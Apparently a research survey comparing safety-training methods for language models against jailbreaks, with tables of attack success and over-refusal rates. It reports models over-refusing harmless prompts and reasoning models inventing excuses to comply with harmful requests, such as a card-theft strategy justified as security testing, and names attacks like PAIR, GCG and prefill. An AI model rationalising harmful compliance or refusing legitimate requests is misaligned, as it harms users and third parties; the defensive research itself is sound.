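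Decoupled refusal training teaches a model to refuse at any point in a response. Each safety example has a harmful request *x*, a refusal and a harmful response *h*, and the loss has two terms:

loss = −log P(refusal | x, h₁, …, h_k) − Σₜ log P("sorry" | x, h₁, …, hₜ₋₁)

The first term trains the model to continue with the refusal after reading a random number *k* of tokens from the harmful response. The second term makes "sorry" more probable as the next token at every position in the harmful response, so a 200-token response trains the model to stop at 200 positions instead of one. The model can therefore judge a request by the answer it has begun, as in Answer-Then-Check. But neither term rewards it for writing the harmful tokens, so the objection to training on hidden harmful drafts doesn't apply.

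Yuan and colleagues trained base versions of Llama-3 and Mistral on 3,000 harmful requests and 60,000 ordinary instructions. The table gives human-judged attack success rates for Llama-3-70B. CodeAttack hides a request in a program that the model has to complete, and CompletingAttack removes the chat formatting so that the model continues the text.

| Attack | Refusal fine-tuning | First term only | Second term only | Both |
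|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 86% | 88% | 28% | 21.5% |
| PAIR | 76% | 78% | 36% | 24% |
| Jailbreak Chat | 41% | 35.5% | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| Self Cipher | 51.5% | 21.5% | 0% | 0% |
| CompletingAttack | 95% | 25% | 5% | 4% |
| AutoDAN | 74% | 36% | 12% | 2% |
| Average | 71% | 47% | 15% | 9% |

One lesson per example was enough to block most completion attacks but did nothing against CodeAttack or PAIR. The average score on three tests of general ability fell only slightly, from 81.9 to 81.4. The method also worked on a finished chat model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, where average attack success fell from 35% to 2% and the average ability score fell from 89 to 87.

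The main drawback was an increase in false refusals on XSTest, from 19% with refusal fine-tuning to 64%. Adding 200 XSTest prompts to the training data lowered the rate to 18% but raised average attack success from 9% to 13%. Yuan and colleagues measured the 18% on the remaining XSTest prompts, which closely resemble the added ones, so the improvement on other harmless requests could be smaller.

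### Dual-objective optimisation

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, also train the model to refuse after a harmful opening. They add unlearning, which makes the harmful response itself less probable. If *ρ* is the probability of that response under the current model divided by its probability under a reference model, the unlearning term is

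loss_unlearn = (2/β) × log(1 + ρ^β)

With β = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, this term is 2.77 when the two probabilities are equal and 0.38 once the response has become a hundred times less likely. The term flattens out as *ρ* approaches zero, so training gradually stops lowering the response's probability. Maximising the ordinary loss on harmful text has no such limit and can damage the model.

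A weighted version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing, such as "cannot". A token's weight is (P_safe / P_ref)^(1/τ), where P_safe is its probability under a model already trained on safety preferences and P_ref is its probability under the reference model. With τ = 5, a token that is 32 times as likely under the first model as under the second has a weight of 2.

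Zhao and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The table shows the Llama results in percent. The second column gives results with harmful openings but without unlearning, and the last gives results for a released circuit-breaker model, which also writes no analysis.

| Test | Original | Harmful openings | Dual objective | W-DOOR | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening supplied | 54.7 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 3.4 | 33.8 |
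| GCG suffixes | 30.7 | 14.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 4.5 |
| AutoDAN | 19.8 | 13.6 | 9.5 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Multi-turn attack | 52.1 | 51.1 | 48.9 | 44.7 | 21.3 |
| HellaSwag accuracy (common sense) | 57.7 | 56.4 | 56.5 | 57.3 | 57.4 |
| XSTest refusals | 40.9 | 39.6 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 40.4 |

Most of the protection against supplied openings comes from training on them, and unlearning adds a few points against suffixes and AutoDAN. The method does little against multi-turn attacks, which gradually lead a conversation from a harmless subject to a harmful one. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the refusal data contained no long conversations. Circuit breakers did better than this method on every attack except supplied openings.

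The XSTest row is hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues describe it as refusals of harmless prompts, but Llama-3-8B refused only 14% of these in the Think-Before-Refusal pilot. The figures may instead cover all 450 XSTest prompts. In that case, a model that refused exactly the 200 harmful ones would score 44%.

### On-policy consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a jailbreak as it would to the plain request behind it. An earlier version fine-tunes the model to answer jailbreaks with its own stored refusals of the plain requests. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) argue in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* that this teaches the model the surface form of the training examples.

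Their version uses two copies of the model. The student reads the jailbreak and writes a response. The teacher, which never changes, reads the plain request and scores each token *yₜ* that the student wrote:

δₜ = log P_student(yₜ | jailbreak, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log P_teacher(yₜ | plain request, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the student begins with "Sure", a word to which it assigns a probability of 0.6 and the teacher assigns 0.001. Then δ is 6.4, and training makes "Sure" less likely. If the student begins with "I'm", to which it assigns 0.3 and the teacher assigns 0.95, δ is −1.2 and training makes the word more likely. Training always uses the student's current responses, including its mistakes. The method depends on the teacher refusing the plain request, so it cannot teach a model to recognise harm that the original model missed.

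Training used 100 HarmBench requests, each with a PAIR-style role-play jailbreak. Of the three models in the jailbreak experiment, only Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 is an ordinary chat model. Its results are below, in percent.

| Test | Original | Stored refusals | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, prepared jailbreaks | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack success, adaptive attacker | 95 | 17 | 0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41 | 39 | 43 |
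| MATH-500 | 89 | 88 | 89 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 84 | 45 | 68 |

The adaptive attacker is a Qwen2.5-7B model that Han and colleagues trained separately against each defended model by reinforcement learning. It had 40 attempts at each of 83 new requests, in eight sessions of five rounds. Zero successes in 83 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%. The 17% comes from the appendix, and the main text gives 12% for the same model, but on-policy training does better by either figure.

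The title's claim of "minimal capability degradation" fits the mathematics and science scores, but the chat model lost 16 points on IFEval. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, fell from 81% to 59% on MATH-500. The attacker also learned from PAIR-style examples, so the results provide little evidence about suffix or cipher attacks. Han and colleagues report no XSTest or OR-Bench results for these models, so it is unclear how many harmless stories they would now refuse.

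### Direct comparisons with written reasoning

The sources covered here don't compare any of the three methods with a model trained to write a safety analysis. Han and colleagues compared theirs only with other consistency training methods, and Zhao and colleagues compared theirs with preference training, circuit breakers and similar defences. Yuan and colleagues' baselines include the training version of goal priority. The prompt version asks the model to write out its thoughts, but Yuan and colleagues state that none of their baselines adds computation at the time of use, which suggests that the trained version doesn't write them.

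Rates from separate papers cannot substitute for a direct comparison, because the attackers, models and judges all differ. A fair test would train two copies of the same chat model on the same harmful requests, one with each method, then run the same adaptive attacks and false-refusal tests on both.

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, come closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. They lightly fine-tuned a chat model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about 1,000 harmful prompts. They then used reinforcement learning to reward safe answers to harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones. With the same prompts and matched training compute, the reasoning model balanced resistance to attacks and compliance with harmless requests better than models trained without reasoning. It also withstood GCG and PAIR attacks better.

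This is evidence that reasoning can provide a benefit beyond training alone, but the model may write up to 4,096 tokens, far more than a short analysis. It also did better than models that learned to reason by supervised fine-tuning, which most short-analysis methods use, so the benefit may depend on reinforcement learning as well as on the reasoning.

Two papers compare direct refusals with written reasoning in reasoning models. *ThinkSafe* (2026) includes a baseline trained on a fixed thought with no analysis, followed by a refusal. After this training, Qwen3-0.6B refused 83.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts. *ThinkSafe* presents such results as a reason to train on explicit safety reasoning, but notes that the methods also differ in data and objectives. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) trained one version of Deepthought-8B on direct refusals and another on reasoning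 chains. Both versions refused the harmful request printed in the paper as an example.

### What an analysis costs

A method without an analysis has a clear advantage in running cost. If a model writes an analysis of *a* tokens for a share *f* of harmless requests, and its answers average *n* tokens, then

extra output = f × a / n

If a model writes a 60-token analysis before every 300-token answer, its output grows by 20%. Think-Before-Refusal is meant to make the model reflect only on sensitive requests. If 2% of harmless requests also trigger a reflection, output on harmless requests grows by 0.4% on average. When the model always writes an analysis, the relative increase is largest for short answers, since 60 tokens before a 30-token answer triple the output.

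### Reasoning that argues for compliance

An analysis can also make a model less safe. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied models trained to reason about mathematics, science or code, without safety examples. The models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and came from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Phi-4. On 313 undisguised harmful requests from StrongREJECT, attack success rates rose from below 5% before the reasoning training to between 60% and 95% after it.

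The models often invented an excuse for the user. When asked for a strategy to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model wrote that this was a problem, then that the user might be a security professional testing defences, and gave the strategy. Other excuses were that the question was hypothetical or meant for a story. Such reasoning preceded 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so it explains only part of the decline.

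Failure to recognize the harm does not seem to be the cause. In more than 85% of the cases with an excuse, the model also wrote that the request was harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked directly, the models labelled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe.

To test the excuses' effect, the researchers took 102 cases from s1.1-7B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They kept the reasoning before each excuse and regenerated the sentence containing it until the new sentence had no excuse. The original sentences raised an internal measure of compliance by 3.1 and lowered an internal measure of perceived harmfulness by 2.9. The replacements changed compliance by only −0.2 and perceived harmfulness by only +0.1. Both measures track the model's internal activity, not its final answers. In a separate test, artificially strengthening the harmfulness signal after an excuse led to more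 refusals.

Yong and Bach remedied this by retraining s1.1-7B with just 50 safety-reasoning examples from the STAR-1 dataset alongside its 1,000 science and mathematics examples. The model then refused over 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. Using more safety examples may cause false refusals. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on STAR-1. Compliance with difficult harmful prompts fell from 87% to 41%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6% to 46%.

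A chat model trained on short safety analyses differs because its training already includes the kind of reasoning that served as the remedy. A fixed checklist also leaves less room for inventing motives than a free chain of thought. Still, a similar failure occurred in Reasoning-to-Defend's cash-machine example, where the model repeated the user's claim of an educational purpose before complying. Later training could also bring the problem back, since s1.1-7B lost its refusals after training on only 1,000 harmless examples. A developer who fine-tunes a safety-trained chat model on mathematics should therefore test its refusals again.

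An attacker who controls the start of the output can also stop the model from writing its analysis.

### Whether the analysis drives the answer

About 37% of the safe responses from Yong and Bach's retrained model still contained an excuse for complying. The model refused anyway, so its answer did not simply follow from what it had written.

Ri and colleagues looked for this kind of disconnect in four reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning. The classifiers predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, where chance is 50%. The text of that first token did little to help predict refusal.

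They also cut each reasoning trace short and sampled eight final answers from each shortened trace. They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where *q* is the share of answers that are refusals. This is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the answers agree. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the average was below 0.2, and 95% agreement would give 0.19.

Turning reasoning off did not change the usual outcome for 70% to 97% of prompts. On the other prompts, reasoning made three models comply more often with both harmful and harmless requests, and made gpt-oss-20b refuse more often. No model got better at both refusing harmful requests and complying with harmless ones.

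Between 15% and 34% of traces switched at least once between favouring refusal and favouring compliance, but 71% to 92% of these switches had no significant effect on the answer. The rest nearly always shifted the answer in the same direction as the text.

These results apply only partly to short analyses. The first fifth of a long reasoning trace may contain more text than a whole 60-token analysis, and could already include the sentence that decides the answer. Being able to predict the answer early also doesn't prove that the reasoning has no effect on it, because a plainly harmful request makes both the analysis and the refusal easy to predict.

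Correlations between the reasoning and the answer are also inconclusive. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) gave four reasoning models 1,000 harmful prompts and found that answers tended to become harmful when the reasoning did. Harmful reasoning could cause harmful answers, or one underlying tendency could produce both. Kim and Kumar describe safety reasoning as often a "rubber stamp" for a decision already made. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) likewise found ethical reasoning alongside refusals in a DeepSeek model, and says the missing test is to remove those steps and see whether compliance rises.

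A model can also write a sound analysis and then give a harmful answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a classifier to track how strongly a model was inclined to refuse as it reasoned. In several reasoning models, the measured inclination dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that close the reasoning.

For chat models with short analyses, three experiments would help to separate the possibilities:

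| Experiment | If the analysis drives the answer | If it only accompanies the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the analysis with one that reaches the opposite verdict | The answer usually changes | The answer usually stays the same |
| Replace it with neutral text of the same length | Attack success rises | Attack success hardly changes |
| Sample several analyses of one prompt, and several answers after each | Answers vary with the analysis | Answers vary equally whichever analysis comes first |

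The first experiment measures

effect = P(refuse | x, "harmful" analysis) − P(refuse | x, "safe" analysis)

If a model refuses 98% of the time after a "harmful" verdict and 10% after a "safe" one, the verdict changes the refusal rate by 88 percentage points. If it refuses 95% of the time after either, the verdict has no effect, however sensible the analysis looks. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a related test on a guard model that reasons in internal activity instead of text. The test replaced that activity with activity from correctly classified examples and measured the change in the probability of the correct label. The results suggest that the hidden reasoning influenced the verdict.

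A swapped verdict may be text the model would never write about that request, so a large effect on the answer shows only that the answer can follow the analysis. Sampling the model's own analyses is closer to ordinary use, but it works only on borderline requests, because the model reaches the same verdict every time on clear ones.

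## How the gains depended on model size

*Think Before Refusal* concludes that larger models benefit more from writing a reflection before they refuse, because they reason better. If so, safety analyses would be least useful for the small chat models that people download most often. The paper's results support its conclusion mainly for the smallest models. Those with two billion parameters or fewer often gained less than larger ones or became less safe. Among models with seven billion or more, the gains varied more by model family than by size.

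### Reflections in 15 base models

The 15 models belong to seven families, each in two or three sizes. The table shows compliance rates in percent on XSTest's harmless prompts, with and without reflections written by GPT-4. The last column, calculated from those rates, is the share of false refusals that the reflections removed:

share removed = (rate with reflections − rate without) / (100 − rate without)

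| Model | No reflection | GPT-4 reflections | Gain in points | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1 2B | 74 | 79 | 5 | 19% |
| Gemma-1 7B | 71 | 90 | 19 | 66% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 89 | 91 | 2 | 18% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 85 | 90 | 5 | 33% |
| Llama-1 7B | 69 | 91 | 22 | 71% |
| Llama-1 13B | 66 | 89 | 23 | 68% |
| Llama-2 7B | 74 | 92 | 18 | 69% |
| Llama-2 13B | 80 | 97 | 17 | 85% |
| Llama-2 70B | 64 | 96 | 32 | 89% |
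| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 92 | 13 | 62% |
| Llama-3 70B | 72 | 88 | 16 | 57% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 78 | 92 | 14 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 67 | 86 | 19 | 58% |
| Falcon 7B | 69 | 95 | 26 | 84% |
| Falcon 40B | 72 | 93 | 21 | 75% |

The two 2B models gained least. In Gemma-1, the gap between 19% and 66% is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The Gemma-2 gap is much weaker evidence. Its 2B model refused about 27 of the 250 harmless prompts before the reflections and about 22 afterwards, so the 18% reduction is a difference of about five prompts.

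Among models of 7B and above, the share of false refusals removed rose steadily with size only in Llama-2, mostly between 7B and 13B. In Llama-1, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Falcon, the larger model lost a slightly smaller share of its false refusals than the smaller one, though each difference could be due to chance. The rank correlation between size and share removed is about 0.3 across all 15 models, but about −0.1 without the two 2B models.

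The larger Gemma-1 model also gained more in the prompt-only pilot. Asking for an explanation removed 12% of the 2B chat model's false refusals and 33% of the 7B chat model's. Both tests used the same model family, so they do not show that 2B models in general benefit less.

### Why raw gains mislead

Reflections reduced false refusals from 33% of the harmless prompts to 14% in the 70B version of Llama-3.1, and from 22% to 8% in the 8B version. The larger model improved by more points, 19 against 14, but it had more false refusals to begin with, and reflections removed a slightly smaller share of them. Llama-3 shows the same pattern.

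Suppose a method removes 60% of false refusals from any model. A model that refuses 10% of harmless prompts gains six percentage points, and one that refuses 30% gains 18, although the method works equally well on both. The share of false refusals removed corrects for this, but it is unstable when a model starts with few of them. For Gemma-2 2B, one more answered prompt would raise the share by almost four points.

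Larger models usually started with more false refusals. Without reflections, the largest model refused more of XSTest's harmless prompts than the smallest in six of the seven families, and more of OR-Bench's hard set in all seven. On OR-Bench, Falcon 7B refused 39% and Falcon 40B refused 75%. Larger models may fit the 200 refusals in the training data more closely, but the developers did not investigate the cause.

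These starting points also count against the paper's stronger claim that larger models make fewer false refusals after reflection training. On XSTest, the largest model made fewer false refusals after training than the smallest only in the Gemma-1 and Llama-2 families. On OR-Bench, the largest model made more in every family, though by only one point in Gemma-2.

The OR-Bench results also weaken the evidence about 2B models. On that test, GPT-4's reflections removed 47% of Gemma-1 2B's false refusals and 31% of Gemma-1 7B's, whereas on XSTest the 7B model improved more. With Gemma-2, the larger model improved more on both tests. On OR-Bench, the reflections removed 7% of false refusals at 2B and 22% at 9B.

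### Training on reasons alone, from 2B to 72B

Kim and Kim repeated their comparison of refusal statements and rationales on smaller and larger base models. The table combines those runs with their main results. The first three numeric columns show percent compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts, and the last shows percent compliance with MaliciousInstruct's harmful requests after rationale-only training.

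| Model | Statement only | Statement, then rationale | Rationale only | MaliciousInstruct, rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 40 | 47 | 66 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50 | 44 | 68 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 47 | 72 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31 | 37 | 65 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 53 | 42 | 79 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 39 | 71 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38 | 50 | 75 | 2 |

Training on rationales alone produced the fewest false refusals at every model size. Compared with statement-only training, it raised compliance by 26 points in Gemma-2-2B, 36 in Qwen2.5-3B, 37 in Llama-3.1-70B and 26 in Qwen2.5-72B, so both small and large models benefited.

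Whether the gain grows with model size depends on the baseline. When the baseline is statement-only training, the gain shrinks with size in Gemma and Qwen and grows in Llama. When the baseline is the full response, with both statement and rationale, all three trends reverse. Qwen's gain then rises from 25 points at 3B to 28 at 7B and 37 at 72B, while Llama's falls from 32 at 8B to 25 at 70B. Each figure comes from a single training run, so these trends may only be random variation between runs.

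The smaller models lost more safety. Switching from statements to rationales raised compliance on MaliciousInstruct from 1% to 10% in Gemma-2-2B and from 0% to 7% in Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 0% to 2% in Llama-3.1-70B and 0% to 3% in Qwen2.5-72B. The gaps are only a few prompts in a hundred, but after rationale-only training the smallest model complied most often in all three families.

Part of this increase may come from the scoring, since the second judge found much lower rates for the Llama and Mistral models it rescored. On AdvBench, rationale-only training instead lowered compliance by one point in both small models.

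*Think Before Refusal* also found its smallest models less safe, but the reflections accounted for little of the difference. With GPT-4's reflections, the two 2B models complied with 12% and 20% of XSTest's harmful prompts, compared with 2% to 6% for the models between 7B and 9B and at most 4% for the larger ones. Without reflections, the 2B models complied with 10% and 17%. Two hundred safety examples were apparently too few for models of that size, with or without reflections.

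### Reasoned refusals in very small models

*ThinkSafe* covers the widest range of small sizes within one family. It trained Qwen3 reasoning models on safety reasoning that the models had written themselves. The models were instructed that a prompt was harmful and that they should refuse, and Llama Guard 3 filtered the results. The comparison here is with the direct-refusal baseline, which has no written analysis. The harmful-response rates below are averages calculated from the separate rates on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak.

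| Qwen3 model | Harmful responses: original / direct refusal / reasoning | XSTest false refusals: original / direct refusal / reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63% / 31% / 37% | 5% / 84% / 6% |
| 1.7B | 47% / 27% / 23% | 1% / 62% / 2% |
| 4B | 30% / 24% / 6% | 1% / 32% / 3% |
| 8B | 26% / 18% / 6% | 0% / 38% / 1% |

Safety reasoning removed 40% of harmful responses at 0.6B, 52% at 1.7B and about 80% at 4B and 8B. Most of the improvement with size came below 4B, which fits the idea that very small models have trouble learning from safety reasoning. At 0.6B, training on direct refusals stopped more harmful responses, but the resulting model also refused most harmless prompts.

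The two methods use different training data, so a second experiment better isolates the effect of the reasoning. It removed the reasoning from the refusals and left it in the harmless responses. The paper averaged the three harmful-response rates and the XSTest false-refusal rate, so lower is better. Removing the reasoning improved this average slightly for Qwen3-0.6B, from 29.6% to 27.0%, but worsened it from 29.5% to 44.4% for a 7B DeepSeek-R1 model and from 19.1% to 33.7% for an 8B one.

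The small model comes from a different family than the other two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. These are also reasoning models, and removing the reasoning from their refusals forces them to switch between thinking and not thinking. The paper suggests that this switching may itself disrupt them. A chat model doesn't normally think before it answers, so removing the reasoning might hurt it less.

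*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) trained six chat models between 0.5B and 14B on the safety reasoning of larger models, and tested two of them against the PAIR jailbreak attack with up to eight rounds per request. The attack's success rate fell from 88% to 68% on Llama-3.2-1B and from 68% to 18% on Qwen2.5-7B. The 7B model improved far more, but it also came from another family, started out safer and learned from a different teacher.

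Larger teachers wrote safer responses to the training prompts, but Pathmanathan and Huang found that the students trained on those responses were not reliably safer. However, training Qwen2.5-14B on the reasoning of a very small teacher, a 1.5B model, cut the student's general ability by 48% to 57%.

Another possible remedy is to introduce safety reasoning during pre-training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added safety reflections to the pre-training text of models with 135 million to four billion parameters. At every size, attacks succeeded less often against these models than against models that saw reflections only after pre-training. They were also better at classifying safety, although the models that saw reflections later improved rapidly with size. The paper suggests that larger models can learn this task from fewer kinds of examples, which would explain why a small fine-tuning set helps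 a very small model less.

### Jailbreak resistance in larger models

Zhu and colleagues tested Reasoning-to-Defend on two sizes of Vicuna. After training, the hand-written jailbreak still succeeded 37% of the time on the 7B model but 12% on the 13B model, a difference of more than four standard errors on 100 requests. After ordinary safety tuning, it succeeded 31% of the time on both models, so Reasoning-to-Defend did better than ordinary safety tuning only on the larger model.

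On JailbreakBench, the larger Vicuna's advantage is limited to that one story template. The PAIR and GCG attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time on either trained model.

In a footnote, Zhu and colleagues attribute the weaker results of Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B to their relatively small size. But on the hand-written jailbreak, models of nearly the same size ranged from 0% for Qwen2-7B to 37% for Vicuna-7B, a wider gap than the one between the two Vicuna models.

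Wang and colleagues' guideline method had a similar advantage over plain refusals in the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3.1. This does not support the idea that the gains increase steadily with size, but it shows that reasoning can still help a 70B model against jailbreaks that plain refusals fail to stop.

### Reasoning skill at similar sizes

The GCG attack still worked on Yang and colleagues' Mistral-7B model but never on their Llama-3.1-8B model. The failures mostly involved misinformation and illicit or violent acts. Yang and colleagues suspected that the cause was Mistral's weaker reasoning, not its size. Before training, Mistral scored 50% on GSM8K and Llama scored 86%, so the two models did differ greatly in mathematical reasoning.

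However, GCG also never succeeded on Llama after training on plain refusals, so the gap between the two models existed without the analysis. Adding the analysis lowered GCG's success rate on Mistral by 50 points, so the weaker reasoner benefited more, at least partly because Llama's rate was already zero. GPT-4o also judged the reasoning in both models' refusals correct about 99% of the time, but this is weak evidence about the reasoning in the attacks that succeeded.

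Across the 15 base models, the share of false refusals removed did not rise with GSM8K accuracy, as it should have if reflections worked better in models that reason better. The rank correlation was weak and negative, at about −0.26. Falcon 7B scored only 4% on GSM8K but lost 84% of its false refusals on XSTest, while Llama-3.1 70B scored 71% and lost 58%. GSM8K tests school mathematics, which may be a poor measure of a model's ability to recognise what a user wants.

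### Other differences between small and large models

The model family affects the results even when every model starts without safety tuning. Among the 7B to 9B base models in *Think Before Refusal*, the share of false refusals removed on XSTest ranged from 33% to 84%. Families differ in pre-training text and design, so a comparison between a small model from one family and a large model from another reflects those differences as well as size.

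Finished chat and reasoning models also differ in their earlier safety tuning. In the Qwen3 family, the original 0.6B model gave harmful responses 63% of the time and the 8B model 26%, so the larger model had less to learn. Pathmanathan and Huang found that unsafe answers after training resembled the original model's behaviour more than safe ones did. They sampled eight responses to each prompt and chose the one whose internal activity was least like the original model's. Across seven teacher models and six student models, this lowered attack success by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the test.

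Surveys of released models also show these differences. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no consistent relationship between size and safety, and in most open model families the larger models were more vulnerable to attacks. *aiXamine* (2026) compared versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B that were trained differently after the base stage. These versions often differed more in safety than models from unrelated developers did. The paper describes this later training as more important than size, but suggests that models below some minimum size may be unable to learn complex safety behaviour.

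When a model trains on reflections it wrote itself, its size can affect both how good the reflections are and how well it learns from them. Training Llama-2 on its own reflections removed 19% of false refusals on XSTest at 7B, 60% at 13B and 78% at 70B. Training it on GPT-4's reflections removed 69%, 85% and 89%. The gains rose much more steeply with size when the reflections were self-written, which suggests that the 7B model was held back mainly by the quality of its own reflections.

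Larger models did not always write more useful reflections, though. Self-written reflections removed 65% of false refusals in Llama-1 7B but 41% in Llama-1 13B, and 32% in Llama-3.1 8B but 24% in Llama-3.1 70B. On OR-Bench, only Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3 70B, at opposite ends of the size range, did better with their own reflections than with GPT-4's.

*ThinkSafe* has the same complication, because each Qwen3 model wrote its own reasoning. The poor result at 0.6B could come from bad training text, difficulty learning from it, or both. Swapping the training text between the 0.6B and 8B models, with the same prompts, would help distinguish these explanations.
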